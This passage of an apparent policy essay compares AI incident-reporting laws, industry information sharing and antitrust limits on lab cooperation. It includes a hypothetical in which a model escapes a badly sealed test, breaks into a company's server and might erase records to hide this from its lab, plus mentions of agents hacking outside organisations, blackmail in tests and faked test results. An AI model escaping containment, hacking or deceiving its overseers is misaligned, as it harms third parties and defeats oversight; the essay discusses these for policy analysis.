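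New York copied most of this. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes how the amendment brought the law closer to California's. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York Senate, 2026) uses the same thresholds and four kinds of incident. But the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 labs do not yet have to file reports with New York.

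The New York deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a lab can't extend it by putting off the decision. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the large developers will pay its running costs.

California gives whistleblowers more protection. A lab may not punish or silence an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large labs must also let such employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. According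 to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

These protections would often not cover a researcher who believed that her lab was withholding a useful safety method. Withholding it does not violate SB 53, and she might struggle to show that it created a specific danger of catastrophe. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, a general directive protects whistleblowers, and the Code lists an absence of retaliation among the signs of a healthy culture. But the Code's drafters thought the law still had gaps and asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel.

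Congress could override both state laws. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and neither that order nor the White House's October 2026 reporting mandate is an act of Congress. Both states also let a lab comply with a federal reporting rule instead of their own if state officials find it at least roughly as strict, though the lab would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

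| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
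| Reportable incident | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds, involving death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
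| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidential? | Yes, under Article 78 of the Act | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass it to other public bodies | The same |
| Do rivals see it? | No | Only anonymised, combined information in a yearly report, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 |
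| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive; the Code discourages retaliation | Protects staff who handle critical-incident risk; anonymous internal channel at large labs | No provision of its own |

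### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a large lab is testing how well an unreleased model can hack, in an environment that should be sealed but has been set up wrongly. The model reaches the internet, guesses the password to a real company's server and copies a few files. The lab notices the next day and tells the company, which spends a few thousand dollars checking its systems. California would not require the lab to report the incident, and neither would New York once its law takes effect, but the EU might.

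SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, and this one fits none of them. No one accessed or altered the lab's own model weights, no one was killed or hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The fourth kind involves deception, and a model that gets out of a badly built test hasn't deceived anyone.

The lab might have to report the incident if the model had also erased records to hide the break-in from the lab. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because the lab designed this one to measure hacking. But the lab would have to report only if the deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the lab would make that judgement first. If it decided the incident qualified, it would have 15 days to tell California and, from January, 72 hours to tell New York.

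California officials might still learn something about the original break-in. If the lab treats the test as internal use and revises its assessment of catastrophic risk, the next quarterly summary should reflect the change. But the summary could arrive months later, and the law doesn't require it to describe the incident.

EU law may not cover the model at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before their release, but the Code calls on signatories to track incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise the question of whether the law covers models before release.

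OpenAI told the AI Office that in July 2026 its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports in future cases.

If the Act does cover the model, the lab must decide whether the break-in was serious. The Code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so a cautious signatory would probably report. A less cautious one could argue that the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's, that the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and that copying a few files does not seriously harm property. This argument would be weaker if the files contained personal data, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right.

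The lab might also call the break-in a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't need their own report. A company mentions them only if they form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident it is already reporting.

Most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were milder than this one, so these laws would have left much of that disclosure to the company's discretion. Their thresholds depend mainly on how much harm an incident does, but how much other labs can learn from it depends on its cause. A break-in that costs a few thousand dollars may reveal a mistake that several labs have made in setting up their tests, while a fatal accident may reveal nothing they don't already know.

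### What rivals can learn

Even when a lab must report an incident, its competitors learn little. A California report can be a few sentences long and need not explain the cause. The EU's final report is far more useful, since it must include the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. Another lab could use that information to check its own model, but the AI Office must keep it confidential.

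Under these laws, incident information will reach other labs mainly through yearly state reports. California's first is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. The reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, and leave out anything that would reveal a trade secret or weaken a developer's security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which lab was responsible.

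By contrast, both states require large labs to publish their safety policies in a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, labs must also publish a report that summarises the results. California requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A lab can redact trade secrets from either document, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years.

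A competitor could learn from such a document that a lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests in less common languages, but probably not how the lab generates the training conversations or how many it uses. The EU's Code requires even less publication. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

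The AI Office receives much more information. Signatories must give it their full model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, and must supply detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards on request. The office could end up holding several labs' working methods, with a duty to keep each lab's methods from the others.

The Code encourages labs to cooperate. Its introduction recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and mentions agreements to exchange information about systemic risk. But this is a statement of principle, and a signatory can keep all its methods to itself without breaking any commitment.

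Another of the Code's principles may spread techniques indirectly. Signatories accept that managing systemic risk will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, so once a lab publishes a better method, its rivals may have to use it or explain why something else works as well. This could also discourage a lab from publishing an effective but expensive safeguard, because doing so could raise the standard that the lab itself has to meet.

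New York has left the most room for stronger rules. Its new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, including information after a critical incident and "sharing plans and protocols". The office might use this power to make labs publish what they learned from an accident, but these examples don't suggest that legislators had training methods in mind.

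### Making labs publish

A duty to share safety techniques would therefore need new legislation. The post *On closed-door AI safety research*, which proposes a duty to publish, suggests that independent third parties could decide what labs must release. Publication would help competitors and academic researchers, but it would also help attackers, so the third parties would have to withhold jailbreaks and other dangerous details.

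Such a duty would be hard to enforce, but a system like the EU's could help. A regulator that already receives detailed descriptions of a lab's safeguards can compare them with what the lab has published and ask about any differences. This would work for methods a lab uses in its models, but would miss those it developed and then shelved, such as a remedy that cost too much to run.

The post also raises the objection that labs might invest less in safety research if they had to give away the results. The algebra of know-how trading shows when this is likely. R stood for what a method is worth to a lab whose rival also has it, and ΔR for the extra value of having it exclusively. Let C be the cost of developing the method. A lab that can keep the method secret will develop it if R + ΔR is greater than C, but a lab that must publish it will do so only if R alone is greater than C.

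With the earlier figures of R = 7 and ΔR = 4, a method that costs less than 7 is still worth developing under a duty to publish, and every lab then gets it. A method that costs between 7 and 11 is no longer worth developing, so no lab develops it. Methods that cost less than 7 may also go undeveloped if each lab hopes that another will pay for them. A lab that spends 5 on a method worth 7 gains 2, but it would gain 7 if it waited and a rival published the method first.

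One remedy is to pay labs to publish. The post suggests tax breaks for published research that demonstrably improves a model's results on independent safety tests. In the example, a method that costs 10 would need a subsidy of just over 3. But a government would not know these figures, and would spend part of the money on papers that labs would have published anyway. Tying the tax break to test results would at least keep labs from collecting it for trivial work, although it would exclude research that finds a problem without solving it.

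A safety standard could have much the same effect without a subsidy. If a lab can't legally sell a model until the model meets the standard, a method of meeting it is valuable even when every rival has it, which makes R larger. A duty to publish would remove most of the head start that a lab gains under strict standards by keeping its methods secret, and the standard would preserve the motive to do the research. The two rules may work better together than either would alone.

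Legislators could also limit the duty to knowledge that is essential for safety, as Sandhaus and colleagues recommend in the 2025 study of self-driving cars that the post quotes. But people in that industry told them that how a company collects and labels its data can reveal important features of its models. The same problem would arise at AI labs, where a safety method may work mostly because of the choice of training data.

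The fear of bad publicity, on the other hand, is a reason to require disclosure. A reader commented under the post that newspapers had vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model resorted to blackmail, and that the company was being punished for its openness. If every lab had to publish such findings, journalists could compare several models, and an honest lab would no longer look like the only one with a problem.

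## The case for a members' agreement, and the limits antitrust law sets

No legislature has required AI labs to share safety techniques with their rivals, but labs can agree among themselves to do so. Members can set precise terms, though these don't bind developers that stay out. Bessemer steel makers had such a contract from 1866, and their engineers also kept sharing with each other as friends.

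Competitors who make such an agreement have to consider antitrust law. Relying on unwritten norms doesn't exempt them, because a court can treat an unwritten understanding between rivals as an agreement.

### What the Forum's members signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. At first the Forum worked with material its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI published reports on people who had misused its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them. It also worked with the members' experts and lawyers for about a year to determine what the members could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Forum announced the resulting agreement on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces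 First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The four founders signed it, along with Amazon and Meta, which had joined the Forum by then.

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The second is threats, which include the people trying to break into or manipulate a model, their methods, and the technical traces they leave. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, to carry out cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

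Members may use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. Most of these permissions are expressly limited to safety and security work, so a lab would break the terms if its sales staff used a rival's warning to disparage that rival.

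The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope is a strength because it lets the Forum bring together the teams that work on a given risk and spares them large amounts of information they can't use. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, made the same point to Congress in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) urges policymakers to build on existing channels of this kind and to value the usefulness of information over its volume.

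The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that in nearly a year members had exchanged material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from a biologist or security engineer with a legitimate purpose or from an attacker. In May 2026 the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it did not describe any. It also planned to let other frontier developers take part.

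The Forum has not published the agreement itself, the amount each member shares, or the penalty for breaking the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply most of the information. The members are better placed to know, because a shared channel makes it obvious when a company sends nothing, which is harder to see when engineers trade favours by telephone. But a company can keep sending minor jailbreaks while withholding its most important findings, and the other five would have no way of knowing.

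Such a company may not be breaking the agreement. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary and says it enables members to share, which suggests that each member chooses what to send and that the firm obligations fall on the recipient. If so, the agreement, like the chefs' norms, does not oblige anyone to share.

### Are alignment techniques included?

Alignment techniques are methods for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The post on closed-door safety research expressed doubt that the agreement covers them, and none of the three categories mentions them.

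Some evidence suggests that members do exchange remedies. The Forum lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things they have shared, and the permitted uses of shared information include safety research and generating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. But the permitted uses cover only what a recipient may do with information it already has. A lab that hears about a flaw could generate its own training data without learning how the other lab fixed it.

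On the most plausible reading, the agreement lets a member describe a remedy along with the flaw it fixes, but was not written to spread general methods like constitutional AI. Members could settle the matter by adding a category for remedies. The lab with the best alignment research would lose the most from this change because it would have more to give than to receive, so it might ask for something in return, such as the right to see the other labs' test results.

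### A standards body and a White House accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought industry should provide most of the money, so that the organisation could afford good researchers and enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing.

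By late September the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not set out how it would enforce those standards.

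Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members' books, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. An expelled broker loses most of its business, but a lab that left the planned Authority could carry on as before, since the law would not require it to join. The labs originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

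The Authority could still help labs learn from one another. Shared testing standards would spread evaluation methods, because a common test has to be explained to everyone who takes it. If members reported incidents to the Authority and it passed on the causes, they would learn much more than they will from the yearly state reports. It is unclear from the published accounts of the plan whether members would see each other's reports.

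On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it independently, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

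Only one of the terms Mascellino reports concerns cooperation between the companies, an agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Nothing obliges them to share techniques, warnings or accounts of incidents with each other. Five of the six had promised more in 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that those commitments included technical collaboration as well as information sharing. The Accord has stronger provisions than the 2023 commitments for checking whether companies keep their promises, but weaker ones for sharing.

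The meetings may spread some techniques anyway, because a lab that proposes a best practice has to explain it. The meetings also include SpaceX and Nvidia, which don't belong to the Forum. Auditors could spread know-how too, as consulting engineers did among Cleveland's blast furnaces. An auditor who has worked for two labs can tell one that its monitoring is too weak without breaking a promise to keep the other's methods confidential.

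| | Forum agreement | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Start | March 2025 | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | September 2026 |
| What members may learn from one another | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Testing methods, perhaps causes of incidents | Best practices |
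| Known duty to share techniques | None | None | None |
| Penalty for a breach | Not public | Not yet set out | Loss of reputation |

### The case against letting labs police themselves

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarised the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Shortly before, Bill Gates had said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical.

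One reply is that government had offered few alternatives. The labs asked for federal oversight before going ahead without it, and an existing body can acquire legal powers later, a possibility the Accord allows for by mentioning eventual laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, pointed to airlines as an industry whose companies help one another on safety, but airlines also answer to a government regulator. In other hazardous industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, self-regulation has worked better when a regulator backed the industry's own body.

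Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

His worry has precedent. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring. The association is a private body, but most American states and cities adopt its electrical code as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steelmakers had no immunity from antitrust law. Large AI labs could likewise write a test that costs more than a small company can afford, or one that their own models pass easily.

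The complaint applies much better to standards than to shared warnings. If customers insist on a certificate that Cohere can't get, Cohere loses sales. If the Forum's members tell each other about a jailbreak and don't tell Cohere, Cohere's models are less safe than they could have been, but it can still sell them. The remedy there is to let Cohere in or to publish more, and neither requires the large labs to share less.

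### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves ("per se"), such as those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and won't consider arguments that a particular one did more good than harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all bring cases, and a private company that wins can normally collect three times its losses.

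Felstead goes through the ways in which labs might cooperate on safety. Most of them probably pass.

| What the labs do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Exchange accounts of incidents or test each other's released models | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Rule of reason, but riskier if the tester learns release dates or product plans |
| Agree to release a new model later than planned | Possibly illegal per se, as a restriction of output |
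| Agree on a minimum price for their safest models, to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |
| Agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicated work | Illegal per se |

Labs that share a safety technique have a good defence under the rule of reason, because sharing gives customers better products and leaves the labs free to compete on everything else. They should still not discuss prices, launch dates or customers' names, because rivals who know one another's plans can avoid competing even without an agreement to do so.

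Labs that agree to slow down are in a much weaker legal position than labs that share safety techniques, and good intentions may not protect them. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful, even where public safety is at stake. Labs could therefore argue that sharing a technique improves their models, but not that their models would be safer if they competed less.

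The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead considers four versions that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If a lab decides by itself to stop work on a dangerous model, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If several labs sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, the risk is considerable. A common auditor who tells all the labs to stop when one fails might make the arrangement easier to defend, but one lab's failure would still restrict the others' output. A law requiring the labs to pause would remove the problem, since obeying a law doesn't violate the Sherman Act.

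OpenAI has already made a promise of this kind. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead notes that it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

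White House approval would not protect the Accord's regular meetings either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies that had conspired to raise petrol prices were not immune just because federal officials knew about the scheme and tacitly approved of it.

### How much the law deters

Antitrust law can discourage safety sharing even if most of it is legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that each case depends on its facts, so a company's lawyers can't simply tell researchers to call their counterparts at other labs. Researchers have to ask permission first, and busy ones may not bother. The steel engineers who traded know-how by telephone would have traded much less if every call had needed a lawyer's approval.

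The clearest evidence comes from Meserole, who told Congress, according to Just Security, that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to recognise distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The two men were talking about different things. Setting a common standard is routine in many industries, while joint action against distillation could mean that several companies refuse to serve the same customers.

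Labs also have a motive to exaggerate their fear of antitrust law, because it gives them a respectable reason to keep their methods secret. An exemption would show how many of them were sincere. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI supports one partly because companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent."

### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal provision protecting a defined kind of conduct from liability. American law already has one for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the authorities pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses. Felstead thinks much safety research would qualify, including jointly designed tests.

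The 1993 Act protects people who make or carry out a contract, so it suits a members' agreement better than an informal phone call. Just Security considers this a serious defect, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can't wait for a contract and a notification. The Act also does not protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend the Act to let labs agree to a pause if they tie it to a specific danger, set a time limit and let someone review it.

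The antitrust agencies could act without Congress. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines that included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to do harm, such as those whose partners together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading labs would have been too big for that zone, but their lawyers could at least learn from the guidelines how the agencies judged collaborations. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead suggests replacing them with guidelines that expressly cover AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a planned collaboration, but the answer often takes months. Neither guidelines nor an opinion would stop a private company from suing.

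Cybersecurity went through the same stages a decade ago. Companies told the agencies that their lawyers had warned them against sharing information about hackers with competitors. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing, and the following year Congress enacted an exemption. Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal. It mainly made the law clear enough for lawyers to approve the sharing.

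Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a similar exemption for AI in July 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk:

1. Theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
2. Help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
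3. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
4. A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
5. AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
6. Unauthorised access that creates one of them or benefits a hostile country.

The bill would cover some alignment techniques that may fall outside the Forum's categories, because it covers information meant to prevent or mitigate a risk as well as information about the risk. A method of stopping a model from deceiving its supervisors would fall under the fourth heading. A method of getting a model to refuse dangerous requests in a less common language would qualify if the requests concerned weapons or hacking. A method of reducing a model's flattery of users probably wouldn't qualify.

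Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security, with no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serving other purposes. The recipient would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for anything else. These requirements are manageable for a jailbreak but awkward for a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as one that stops a programming model from faking its test results. The more a technique improves the product, the harder it would be to prove that the labs shared it only for security.

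The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department what risk they were worried about and what the scope of the delay would be. The department would have to keep the notice secret. It could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their good faith, or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, lists supporters including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. Just Security's article is also a supporter's account, since it comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the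 year. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim.

### The dress designers' boycott

Dress designers in the 1930s, like chefs and comedians, had trouble with copying. Other manufacturers sold cheaper copies of their new designs, which neither patents nor copyright protected. In 1932 the designers and the firms that made their dresses formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America and organised a boycott against what they called "style piracy", rather than relying on gossip and shame.

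Members registered their designs with the Guild and refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because they feared losing their supplies. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and its own tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, with a right of appeal. The Guild put shops that refused to cooperate on a list of red cards. It audited its members' books and heavily fined anyone who sold to a red-carded shop. Textile makers joined in and sold only to dressmakers who agreed not to use copied fabrics.

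A shop could not easily do without the Guild, because in 1936 its members sold more than 38% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $6.75 or more, and over 60% of those at $10.75 or more. The Boston department store Filene's sued and lost in 1937. The FTC then ordered the Guild to stop, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941).

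The Guild argued that copying harmed designers, workers and customers so much that the boycott was reasonable. The FTC had refused to hear much of its evidence of this harm, and the Court agreed that the evidence didn't matter. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the boycott would be unlawful even if every state treated copying as a wrong, because private companies may not band together to punish it. He called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and its own courts. The FTC also didn't need to show that the Guild had raised prices, because the boycott aimed to suppress competition from copies and to pressure shops and manufacturers that didn't want to take part.

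The Guild also had rules that went well beyond copying and made it look more like a cartel than a defender of originality. It regulated the discounts its members could offer, kept them from contributing to retailers' advertising, and helped local groups decide when shops could hold special sales.

Labs that share safety techniques do nearly the opposite of what the Guild did, because they help their rivals copy their methods. The Forum's published terms don't put pressure on customers or suppliers or regulate sales. Its members together have a large share of the market, as the Guild's did, but that isn't illegal if they do nothing more anticompetitive together than exchange jailbreaks. A rule that labs should credit each other's methods would also be legally safe, as long as nobody organised a boycott of labs that broke it.

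A standards body could come closer to doing what the Guild did. Suppose the Authority's members agreed not to buy computing power from any company that also served an uncertified lab. They would be using their power as customers to shut out a rival, much as the Guild used its power over shops. Nvidia's place in the Accord creates a similar danger. If Nvidia and the labs agreed that it would sell no chips to a developer that ignored the Accord, Nvidia would be doing what the textile makers did. The labs might sincerely believe the developer was reckless, but the dress designers' sincerity did not make their boycott legal.

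The case also limits how labs can enforce informal norms. Chefs and comedians punish an offender by refusing to deal with him, a threat that works best when everyone joins in. Antitrust lawyers call an agreement among competing companies to do this a group boycott. The Schiff–Banks bill would not help, because its protection for sharing expressly excludes boycotts.

Antitrust law allows some exclusions. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, since a cooperative needs rules to work. It would have been stricter if the group had dominated the market or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. By that test, the Forum could probably expel a member that leaked confidential warnings. But as the Forum's warnings become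 more valuable, an expelled lab could more plausibly argue that it can't compete without them.

Labs have safer ways to punish an offender. A lab can truthfully tell the others that a rival misused its warning, and each can then decide for itself whether to keep sharing with that rival. Courts don't treat similar decisions as an agreement merely because companies made them at about the same time. Continuing to send the offender urgent warnings protects its users and gives it weaker grounds to sue.

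## Do the conditions for informal norms hold among AI labs?

Labs can lawfully stop sharing with a rival that misuses a confidential warning, as long as each decides alone. Whether the threat of being cut off would deter misuse depends on what kind of group the labs are. Researchers who have studied ranchers, fishermen and traders broadly agree on the kind of group in which such informal pressure works.

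### What norms need

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how cattle ranchers settle disputes in Shasta County, in rural California. As Fauchart and von Hippel recount, essentially none of the ranchers knew the state law on who pays for a boundary fence. Their own norm was to divide the cost roughly in proportion to how many animals each neighbour kept along the line. A large rancher never asked a small landowner for money, although the law would have allowed it. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* summarises Ellickson's 1991 conclusion that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' welfare. By close-knit he meant that power is spread widely among the members and that news of what they do travels easily. His conclusion did not extend to the welfare of people outside the group, who in the case of AI include nearly everyone who uses a model.

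The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed jointly, some of them for centuries. In 1990 she listed eight features the long-lasting ones tended to share. People knew who had a right to use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. Users watched one another, or hired monitors who answered to them. Penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders, and people could settle disputes easily. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and large systems were made up of smaller ones in layers.

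Ostrom's villagers mostly had to stop one another from taking too much of something that runs out. A safety technique doesn't run out, and the danger is that labs contribute too little. A closer comparison is the labour that farmers owed for maintaining a shared canal, but everyone could see which farmers had stayed at home, and it is harder to tell when a lab is withholding a technique.

Bendor and Swistak (2001) proved in *The Evolution of Norms* that bystanders have to punish offenders too, a requirement that neither Ellickson's thesis nor Ostrom's list explains. The study of French chefs relied on this result. In their running example, two players each get 3 if they exchange favours and 1 if neither helps. A player who takes a favour without returning it gets 5, and the other gets 0. If there is a 90% chance of another exchange after each one, a steady run of 3s is worth 30 in total.

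Some members of the group are retaliators, who stop helping anyone who cheats them, and others are pushovers, who keep helping regardless. As long as nobody cheats, both kinds earn 30 from each partner, and nothing prevents pushovers from becoming common. A cheat who then arrives earns 14 from each retaliator (5 once, then 1 in each later round) but 50 from each pushover. Once pushovers make up more than four-ninths of the group, a cheat earns more than an honest member.

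Private retaliation therefore can't keep a norm stable for good. The norm becomes stable if the group also treats anyone who keeps helping a known cheat as an offender, because tolerating cheats then puts a member at a disadvantage. The Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who employed agents in distant ports, had a norm of this kind. According to Fauchart and von Hippel, none of them would hire an agent who had failed any other trader.

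Punishing someone on another person's behalf takes effort and mostly benefits others. Carpenter and Matthews (2010), in *Norm Enforcement*, modeled bystanders who react to a breach almost by reflex, and found two stable outcomes. General punishment survives in only one of them, so a group may instead settle into not intervening when others are wronged.

These accounts can be reduced to five conditions:

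1. The group is small and stable enough for members to know one another's record.
2. Members can see a breach.
3. The group controls something the offender needs.
4. Members who were not harmed punish the offender too.
5. Members agree on what they owe one another.

Group size seems to be the least important condition, since about 3,000 comedians maintained a norm against joke theft. We can learn more about the other conditions from cases where norms broke down or changed.

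### Where norms gave way

For *Standing Up for Stand-Up*, Pham interviewed several full-time comedians about joke aggregators, who collect other people's jokes and post them on social media, often without naming the author. One of the biggest was Josh Ostrovsky, who called himself The Fat Jew and had 9.5 million Instagram followers when Pham wrote. Comedians had complained about him for years. He told the *Financial Times* that he saw no point in flying around the world to perform for hundreds or thousands of people when Instagram reached far more, and companies paid him well to feature their products.

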